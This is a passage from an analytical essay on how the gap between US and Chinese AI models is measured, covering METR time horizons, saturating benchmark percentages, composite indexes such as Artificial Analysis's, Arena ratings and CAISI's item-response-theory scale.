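Between March 2025 and March 2027, the gap in time horizon grows fourteenfold, while the gap in success rate on four-minute tasks nearly halves. The gaps on longer tasks widen over the same period, although success rates have a ceiling and, by the theorem, these gaps must eventually close. The gap peaks after 1.8 years on four-minute tasks, 3.5 years on one-hour tasks and 4.8 years on four-hour tasks, or around the start of 2028. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they modelled tasks that require several correct answers in a row. The leader's advantage lasted longer on tasks that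 required more answers.

An official who reads that bounded measures favour the follower could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the next few years. If the work that matters is already easy for the leader, the follower is probably catching up, but if even the leader usually fails at it, most of the growth in the gap is still to come.

The seven-month doubling time is out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which included more long tasks, gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, although the figure for the whole period from 2019 was still 196 days. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, compared with about 146 on the illustration's trend line. If the leader's horizon doubles every 131 days and everything else stays the same, the two trends diverge more sharply. The horizon gap grows from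 55 minutes in year 2 to 51 hours in year 4, while the gap on four-minute tasks falls from 20 percentage points to 6.

The time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would change the gap in minutes by the same factor on both dates, so the gap would still widen.

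The four-minute row is more doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the AI results and found that it hardly rises as task length goes from about two minutes to 30. This makes a jump in horizon from three minutes to 30 much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. In the illustration, however, each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. The gap on four-minute tasks should still close eventually, but the figures of 10 and 6 points are rough.

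METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The models did worse where success depends on judgement. They designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. A gap measured in hours of automatically checkable work may therefore not carry over to other kinds of work.

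### Do errors explain task length?

If task length rose only as C^0.154, as the argument from loss to task length predicts, the leader's 11.4-fold annual growth in effective compute would increase task length by about 46% a year and double the time horizon every 22 months. METR found a doubling time of seven months, and more recently about four. A seven-month doubling requires an exponent of about 0.49, three times the predicted one.

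Fewer errors per step therefore can't be the whole explanation. When Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts, they found that newer models were also better at using tools and adapting after a mistake. In 12 of 31 unsuccessful attempts, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, compared with two of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1.

There is separate evidence that task length rises as a power of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so that the training methods stayed nearly the same. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, as it would under a power law, but levelled off somewhat at the top. They don't regard the evidence as decisive, because it covers only two families and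 most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks. If the exponent is 0.49, a leader with ten times the compute can complete a ten-hour task when the follower can complete one of a little over three hours. In the earlier example, the follower could complete a seven-hour task.

The assumption of independent steps also fits the data poorly. A model with a constant chance of failing at each step has a half-life, an idea explored in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Its 50% time horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six.

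AI models seem to fail mostly because a task contains something they can't do, and much less because they slip at random. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Across the 26 models that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, while METR's usual type of curve with independent attempts would predict about 60%.

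An error can also make later errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which this happened, except in a model that reasoned at length before acting, whose accuracy stayed fairly steady. A follower whose models recover badly from errors could therefore trail by much more in task length than expected from their error rate on single steps.

The link between loss and errors is not always smooth either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two sets of exam questions started to improve only when loss fell below a certain level. The same threshold appeared when models were scored on the probability they gave to the right answer, so strict marking was not the cause. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in ability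 but not all. If an ability has a threshold, a small lead in loss can mean a large lead in that ability from the time the leader crosses the threshold until the follower does.

Gundlach and colleagues have a broader doubt about their own model, which describes AI that gets ever closer to predicting a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train AI by trial and error and on AI-written text, so it may learn skills that the human text didn't contain. Loss on the human text would then become a steadily worse measure of the gap.

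### Does the follower share in the leader's progress?

Both MIT papers assume that better algorithms reach everyone. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that companies keep some of them secret, but point out that bounded measures still converge as long as some progress is shared. Sharing less progress slows that convergence. If only half of algorithmic progress (measured in logarithms) reached the follower, ρ would fall from 0.55 to 0.34, and the follower's time horizon in year 4 would be 29 minutes instead of 80. The gap on four-minute tasks would narrow only from 18 percentage points in year 2 to 14 in year 4.

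METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as a doubling in the pace of progress, probably due in large part to AI doing the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If American companies gain speed in this way and keep the results secret, followers could fall further behind for years on measures that will eventually converge.

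A follower short of compute may also make less algorithmic progress. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, this progress comes from experiments, which take compute. Halving the growth of a developer's compute then halves the growth of its time horizon, because both training and research slow down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many new algorithms work only at large scale, in which case a small developer would gain little from learning about them. Distillation, by contrast, helps a follower by passing on some of the leader's progress without the leader's methods.

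The theorems also concern how a measure behaves in practice as compute grows, which can differ from what is possible in principle. Time horizon has no ceiling, but giving a finished model more compute per task has so far brought sharply diminishing returns in its horizon. Fogelson and colleagues therefore regard time horizon as a mighty measure for training compute but, on present evidence, closer to a meek one for the compute a model uses while working.

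China is also not a follower with a fixed budget. In the METR illustration, the follower falls more than five months further behind each year and would have been 16 months behind by March 2026, about twice the lag that Epoch AI and CAISI estimate for China. A constant ratio of effective compute predicts a steady lag if the leader's progress is steady, so it is probably the better approximation for the United States and China so far. On that assumption, the US lead should have stayed roughly constant in nines of reliability, widened in hours of work, and narrowed on tasks that both countries' models could already do well.

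## Benchmark percentages and what their ceiling does to a gap

Most published figures for the US lead start from the percentage of test tasks each model gets right. A percentage can't go above 100, so by the theorem on bounded measures the gap should eventually close, though it may widen for years first. The gap's size at any moment depends a good deal on how hard the test is for the two models.

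### The life of a test

Suppose all the tasks on a test are equally hard, and the best US model's odds of success are always four times the best Chinese model's. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4.) Both countries' models keep improving, and the test stays the same.

| Chinese model | US model | Gap in score | Chinese errors per US error |
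|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 1.0 |
| 10% | 31% | 21 points | 1.3 |
| 33% | 67% | 33 points | 2.0 |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points | 3.4 |
| 97% | 99% | 2 points | 3.9 |

The gap in scores on this test widens and then narrows, although the ratio of the odds never changes. A task separates two models only if one solves it and the other fails. When the test is new, few tasks are easy enough for even the better model to solve, and by the end few are hard enough for the weaker one to fail. The ratio of the weaker model's errors to the better model's rises throughout, so an analyst who compared errors would say that the US lead had grown all along.

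A score of zero doesn't show how much a model would have to improve to solve its first task. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 hacking tasks involving V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 of the tasks on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3's score of 0 out of 41 is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 7%.

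CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, seems to be at an early stage, when gaps widen. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, gave the three best open-weight models, all Chinese, between 4% and 12% in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 27%. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 45% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 72% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a revised version. The gap between the two countries' best scores had grown from 15 points to 27, but the ratio of their odds of a correct answer had risen only from 2.7 to 3.1. If that ratio had stayed at 2.7, the gap would still have grown to 24 points, because both scores had moved closer to 50%. The comparison is rough, since the October version had harder questions and let the models run code.

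Eventually a test becomes saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the ceiling that the test hardly separates them. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the IFBench test from its index for this reason. The practical ceiling may be lower than 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

### GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro includes tests at several of these stages. The last column below divides DeepSeek's error rate by GPT-5.5's.

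| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | DeepSeek errors per GPT-5.5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 | 1.0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 | no GPT-5.5 errors |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 | 4.0 |
| FrontierScience (natural sciences) | 79% | 74% | 5 | 1.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (natural sciences) | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.5 |
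| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 7 | 1.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 | 2.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 34 | 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 | 2.3 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek are six points apart on GPQA-Diamond, but DeepSeek makes two and a half times as many errors. It gets 10% of the 198 questions wrong, or about 20, while GPT-5.5 gets 4% wrong, or about 8. That ratio is as large as on PortBench, where the models are 34 points apart. Someone who checks every answer anyway might hardly notice the difference, but a company that lets the model work unsupervised would have to find and fix the extra mistakes.

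Error ratios become unreliable very close to the ceiling. On SMT 2025 the error rates are 1% and 4%, but CAISI rounds its scores to whole percentages, so the true ratio could be anything from 2.3 to 9. Flawed questions also distort the ratio. If the answer key were wrong for four of GPQA-Diamond's questions, so neither model could get them right, the genuine errors would number about 4 and 16, a ratio of four.

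The ceiling explains why the mathematics gaps are so small, but not all the differences between gaps in the table. GPT-5.5 scores between 78% and 81% on four of the tests, so it is about equally far from the ceiling on each, but DeepSeek trails it by five points on FrontierScience, seven on SWE-Bench Verified, 33 on ARC-AGI-2 and 34 on PortBench.

CAISI describes the two tests with the large gaps as held out and uncontaminated, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on the questions. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, has almost the same profile as DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 74% on FrontierScience, 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. So either both companies prepare their models for public tests in much the same way, or the held-out tests are better at separating the strongest models from the next tier.

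### The tests DeepSeek chose and the tests CAISI chose

DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which would place it two months behind rather than the eight months CAISI reported. But DeepSeek itself claimed that its new models trailed the leaders by three to six months, according to Roy's *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google by months*.

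False reporting doesn't seem to be the cause, since CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond and reproduced the score DeepSeek published. A reader could even reach DeepSeek's conclusion by looking at only some of CAISI's results. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on the three mathematics contests and FrontierScience, and trails it by one point on GPQA-Diamond. But it is 14 to 17 points behind on the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

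DeepSeek's choice has some advantages. Outsiders can rerun public tests to catch a false score, and they can compare the result with other developers' published scores. A developer also knows best how to set up its own model. But developers can leave out tests on which they did badly, and public tests are easy to train for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that developers can build practice tasks that closely mimic a public benchmark.

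CAISI avoided these problems by choosing its tests in advance, keeping some of them private and giving every model the same working budget on a given test. But the results still depend on which tests it chose. CAISI built two of the three tests on which DeepSeek trails most, and the average gap on the other six is only four points. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and for the hacking test CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the tasks and estimated the full score statistically. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also says the agency probably has its own political agenda.

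CAISI's suite is probably the better guide to how the two models handle unfamiliar work, because DeepSeek could not prepare for the private part of it. But a customer who mainly wants answers to science questions would find the models closer than the eight-month gap suggests.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from a mentoring programme for AI safety research, compares 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). This excess did not differ significantly between Chinese and American developers (p = 0.29). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce one at least as large as the one observed 29% of the time. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data to check, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

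A score can be inflated without anyone being dishonest. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and budgets.

If developers in both countries report scores five points above independent results, the gap between two self-reported scores is about right. But comparing a Chinese developer's own figure with an independent result for a US model makes the gap about five points too small, and five points is most of the gap on GPQA-Diamond.

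SPAR also measured the gap between the two frontiers in three ways, using data up to 20 March 2026. The results ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%.

### Composite indexes and the Bloomberg percentages

A composite index is a weighted average of several tests, and the result can depend as much on the weights as on the models. In CAISI's results, the plain average of the nine gaps is 14 points. The average rises to 20 if the five fields are weighted equally, as they are when CAISI estimates overall ability, because hacking and abstract puzzles, with one test each, then count as much as mathematics, which has three.

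The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is among the most widely quoted composites. Since October it has consisted of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The tests within a category don't count equally. In coding, for example, FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, makes up 15% of the index, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands, makes up 10%.

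When Artificial Analysis introduced this version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model with 46. Most of that difference comes from three tests. Kimi trailed Opus by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 15% of the weight, and by 31 on HLE-Diamond and 16 on CritPt, which have 10% each. These contribute

0.15 × 25 + 0.10 × 31 + 0.10 × 16 ≈ 8.5 points

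of the 12-point gap. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, by contrast, Kimi had the highest score of any model. Shifting some weight from science to that test would narrow the gap without any change in the models.

The index also includes AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects whose ratings have no natural maximum. To average these ratings with percentages, Artificial Analysis counts 500 as 0% and 2,500 as 100%. If it had set the top at 2,000 instead, differences between models below that rating would count for a third more.

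Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages come from a separate series. TNW describes the 6% for June as the Chinese shortfall on top AI benchmarks. It links the figure to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reaching the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models write and test software with little supervision, and to Chinese models taking two places in LiveBench's global ranking. *LiveBench* combines tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Its maintainers keep adding questions from recent sources so that models are less likely to have seen them in training, and a program marks the answers against known solutions.

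The 6% therefore seems to be the gap between the leading models' scores on tests like these. But TNW doesn't give the formula, or say whether the gap is in percentage points or a share of the US score. If the best US model scored 80% and the best Chinese one 75%, the gap would be five percentage points, or about 6% of the US score.

China Daily attributes October's figure of around 3% to a Bloomberg Intelligence report that followed DeepSeek's September release of V4.1 Flash, and cites Robert Lea, the analyst TNW had quoted on the June figure. The 9%, 6% and 3% are successive figures from one firm, so they don't independently confirm one another.

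The Bloomberg series fell from about 15% early in the year to about 3%, a factor of five. SPAR found that different methods applied to the same data gave results that differed by almost as large a factor. The 3% is therefore a poor figure to compare with anyone else's, though the fall may still be meaningful, since one firm may have used the same method throughout.

The ceiling could account for some of the fall. Suppose the best US model scored 70% early in the year and the best Chinese one 59.5%, which is 15% lower. If the ratio between the two models' odds of answering correctly stayed constant, the gap would shrink to 3% only when the US model reached about 95%. Such a steep rise is less likely on a test whose maintainers keep adding new questions, so Chinese models probably did gain ground on the tests Bloomberg Intelligence used.

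Chinese models did much worse on some other benchmarks. Less than three weeks after the China Daily article, a later version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the new Artificial Analysis index, 45% below the leader.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that reducing the gap to a single "distance" hides which capabilities the models have. His example is Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent benchmark scores but hardly mattered among the AI agents people were using. He also suspects that Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US ones do, though he calls it naive to attribute their success to that alone.

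Artificial Analysis' separate indexes for different professions support Lambert's general point. In early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 in strategy and operations, six in both finance and healthcare, nine in law, 11 in economics and 15 in engineering. The evidence is mixed for one of his more specific predictions, that open models would struggle in specialised fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the training data is more private than computer code. Kimi's largest deficit is in engineering.

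### What happens when new tests replace old ones

Artificial Analysis has to replace tests when they become too easy for models, which can suddenly change the gap. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the switch to version 4.0 lowered the top score from 73 to 50. In June the company introduced version 4.1, which made three tests harder, changed the weights and removed IFBench. Five models appear in the results for both versions.

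| Model | April 2026, version 4.0 | June 2026, version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 54 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 |

Kimi K2.6 went from six points behind GPT-5.5 to 12 behind, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from eight to 11. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from three points behind to nine, so Chinese models were not the only ones to fall further behind. By the company's own figures, the gap between the best open and the best closed model had shrunk from about 13 points to six in the year to April, so the new tests undid most of that year's narrowing. They also moved DeepSeek V4 Pro from last to first among the three Chinese models. Stretching the scale could not change the models' order, so the new version must measure a somewhat different mixture of abilities.

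The same thing happened in October, when the move to version 5 widened the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. This time, more than half the weight went to tests with private questions or answers, which may have removed an advantage Chinese models had on public ones. Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that comparing scores across versions mixes changes in the tests with changes in the models, and keeps the scores from the two versions separate.

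Some of the widening results from the change of questions alone. For the new index, Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of CritPt's 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. If one model solves 56 of the 70 and another solves 42, and both solve those 30, they score 80% and 60% on the full test. On the remaining 40 questions they solve 26 and 12, or 65% and 30%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 35.

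Cloutier and colleagues offer a more substantial explanation for gaps that reopen. In their account, a leading company finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. The researchers divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, because they think it is a mistake to judge all models on one set of benchmarks. They scale each test so that the era's best result is 100, then average the tests with equal weights.

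Tests in the first era included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. The open model Llama 2 started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the gap was only 1.4 points, with DeepSeek V3 scoring 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. But in September OpenAI had already released o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, and harder tests of mathematics and expert knowledge came into use. On these, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1, started 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

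In the third era, the tests cover agents that write software, search the web and handle office work. Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before.

Three eras are few to infer a trend from, and the last figure depends on which closed model is the starting point. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' own tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The first era is also weak evidence about China, because the open model that caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo was Meta's Llama 3.1. Each figure measures the time open models took to catch up with the first closed model of the era, and by then the leaders had usually released something better.

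Lambert describes a market that would produce similar cycles. The leading US companies pay very high prices for new training tasks and data, and followers, often Chinese companies, buy the same material later at a steep discount. He estimates that the focus of testing shifts every 12 to 18 months. Followers would then do better on skills that testers have measured for some time than on those that have just become important.

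New tests and new methods often arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The clearest way to separate them is to score the same models on both the old and new tests. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 were both available in April, so the increase in their gap in June came entirely from the tests and their weights. OpenAI's o1-preview was a new kind of model, so at least part of the gap that reopened in September 2024 was a real advance. Even a well-chosen set of current tests can miss something users care about. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' composite for the third era, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it.

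## Elo ratings and latent ability scales

Percentage scores can't exceed 100, and they change whenever testers replace the questions. Several groups that track the US lead therefore use ratings with no maximum, which a statistical model estimates from people's votes or from results on many tests. Stanford HAI's claim that the gap has "effectively closed" and a US government chart that shows it growing each rest on one of these ratings.

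### How an Elo rating works

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess. Suppose every player has a strength S, and the odds that player A beats player B are S_A ÷ S_B. A player who is twice as strong as an opponent then has odds of two to one and should win two games in three. The rating R puts strength on a logarithmic scale:

R = 400 × log₁₀(S) + a constant.

If we subtract one player's rating from the other's, the constant disappears, and the odds that A wins are

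10^((R_A − R_B) ÷ 400).

A probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so A's expected win rate is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or 91%.

On Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena estimates all the models' ratings together from the whole record of votes, whereas chess federations update ratings after each game or tournament. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that the site no longer calls its ratings Elo scores, but the formula linking ratings to win rates is the same.

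In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest US rating, at 1,503, and Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview had the highest Chinese one, at 1,464. The 39-point difference gives Claude odds of 10^(39 ÷ 400), or 1.25 to 1, so voters who compare the two models should prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time.

### Why a lead of 2.7% means nothing

Stanford HAI reports this lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. But the formula uses only the differences between ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction. The lead would then be 39 ÷ 2,464, or 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 8.4%.

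On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so the same calculation gives a US lead of 58%. Each organisation chose its own zero, so this figure doesn't show that the American lead is 20 times larger on CAISI's tests than on Arena.

Many readers nevertheless saw the percentage. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, an article for Fortune, reported that the US model was ahead "by just 2.7%", which readers could easily misread as meaning that the Chinese model was about 97% as good. An expected vote of 56 to 44 is also a small lead, but it shows how often voters are expected to prefer each model.

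### Did the gap close?

Two editions of the AI Index give the following gaps on Arena. The win rates come from the formula above.

| Date | Edition | US lead | Expected US win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2025 | 103 points | 64% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 23 points | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 5 points | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 39 points | 56% |

Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance* gives the figures of 103 and 23, which it took from the 2025 edition. If we put these beside the 39 points for 2026, the lead shrinks by more than three quarters and then grows by about two thirds.

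But that series mixes two methods. The 2025 edition put the best US model at 1,385 and the best Chinese model at 1,362 in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption*. The 2026 edition gives 1,405 and 1,400 for the same month. It uses Arena's ratings with "style control", which is probably the main reason for the change.

Style control is meant to separate the effect of an answer's content from that of its length and formatting. Voters tend to favour long answers with headings, bold type and lists. Li and colleagues therefore added these features to the statistical model to estimate how much they affect the votes. Length had by far the largest effect. When they first applied the method, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues warn that the correction is imperfect,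 since a longer answer may also be a better one. With style control on, the expected win rate of 56% applies to answers of similar length and formatting.

The fairer comparison is therefore between the two figures in the 2026 edition, 5 points and 39. Arena made other changes between those dates. In July 2025, it strengthened its filters for repetitive prompts, which account for about 10% of votes, and for conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to. It also reweighted votes so that frequently shown models would not dominate, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). In September, it began excluding users with abnormal voting patterns. A further overhaul in January 2026 had minimal effect on rankings, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

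Part of the increase from 5 to 39 points could come from these changes if the February 2025 ratings predate them. But the changes would have to affect Chinese and American models quite differently to account for most of the increase, so the lead probably did grow.

The starting date exaggerates the growth in the gap. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, briefly matched the best American models, so almost any later date would show a wider gap.

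"Effectively closed" is a defensible description of the gap's size. In May 2023 the US led by more than 300 points, which implies that voters would have preferred the American model at least 85% of the time. By March 2026, Dola-Seed was only 17 points behind OpenAI's best model. OpenAI was itself 22 points behind Anthropic, a gap that few people would call large.

The phrase "effectively closed" is misleading as a description of the trend since early 2025. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) had already said that the gap between Chinese and US models "closes", and a year later the gap was larger. The 2026 edition is also inconsistent. It says the gap between closed and open-weight models "reopened" when it grew from 7 points to 49, but that the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed" after growing from 5 points to 39.

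A high Arena rating may also partly reflect adaptation to the site's voters. In an analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that developers may gain an advantage by testing several versions of a model before listing one publicly. They also found that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from the site.

Later ratings are even harder to compare with those from March, because in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts. Arena also found that users in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat. It adjusted the ratings for both effects.

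### Item response theory

CAISI's ratings look like Arena's, but they are based on benchmark results instead of votes. CAISI calculates them using item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question.

The method gives model i an ability θ_i and task j a difficulty δ_j. The probability that the model solves the task is

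p = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. This is the Elo formula with a task in place of the opponent.

CAISI estimates ability and difficulty, which can't be observed directly, from a table showing which models solved which tasks. It searches for the values that best reproduce the table. The more tasks a model solves, the higher its estimated ability, and the more models fail a task, the higher its estimated difficulty. If all the models take the same tasks, solving a hard one raises a model's estimated ability no more than solving an easy one with the same weight. Difficulty matters when models take different tasks, because the estimates then account for some models having taken harder ones.

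CAISI sets the weights. Its five domains count equally in the fit, and the benchmarks within a domain share that domain's weight equally.

The formula has a convenient consequence. The odds of success are e^(θ − δ), so when we divide one model's odds by another's, the difficulty cancels out:

odds ratio = e^(θ₁ − θ₂).

The ratio is the same for easy and hard tasks. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, says this version, known as the Rasch model, has a special status in measurement, partly because comparisons don't depend on which questions the testers chose. Comparisons have this property only if a single ability determines the results, as the model assumes.

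To turn abilities into Elo points, CAISI multiplies them by 400 ÷ log(10), or about 174, and adds a constant. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore mean an odds ratio of

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93% of the time if DeepSeek solves it half the time, and 61% of the time if DeepSeek solves it 10% of the time.

Each rating has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the difference is between about 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18. These ranges account for chance in the results, but not for how a different set of tests might have changed them.

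The benchmark percentages imply a smaller gap than the 14-fold figure, partly because a benchmark score averages over easy and hard tasks. On PortBench, for example, the scores of 78% and 44% give an odds ratio of 4.5. Suppose two models always solve the easiest third of a benchmark's tasks and always fail the hardest third. On the remaining third, one model succeeds 79% of the time and the other 21%, an odds ratio of 14. Their overall scores are then 60% and 40%, an odds ratio of 2.2.

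The ratio is 5.2 on the hacking test but 1.3 on FrontierScience, and averaging doesn't easily explain such a large difference. DeepSeek seems to be much closer to GPT-5.5 in science than in hacking, which a single ability score doesn't show.

GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, another American model, is more than half as large as its 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.6, which led Arena in March, has 999 points on CAISI's scale, only 199 more than V4 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro.

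### Why 39 points and 460 points can both be right

An Arena gap predicts which model's answers people will prefer, and a CAISI gap which model is more likely to solve a task. A model that is much better at solving tasks may win only slightly more votes if most users ask questions that both models can answer.

Suppose a voter picks the correct answer when only one model is right, and otherwise tosses a coin. Let the leader be right with probability p and the follower with probability q. The leader's share of the vote is then

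p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q).

If the follower answers 88% of the questions correctly, a leader with 14 times the odds of a correct answer gets 99% right. By this formula, the leader wins 55.5% of the votes, which gives it an Arena lead of 39 points. If the questions were harder and the follower got half of them right, the same leader would win 72% of the votes and lead by about 160 points.

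The example is artificial, since real voters can't always tell which answer is correct, and the two published gaps are for different pairs of models. But it shows that both gaps could reflect the same underlying lead.

LMArena's data fit this explanation. In November 2025 it introduced a ranking for expert-level prompts. Only 5.5% of prompts qualified, and LMArena reported that these prompts separated the models more sharply. The 39 points therefore matter more to a company choosing a chatbot for everyday questions, and the 460 matter more to one that needs difficult work done without supervision.

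### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, also uses item response theory, but it works with each model's average score on a benchmark instead of its result on each task. The researchers who developed the method, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, chose averages because results for individual tasks are often unavailable. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

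σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. CAISI's version has no slope.

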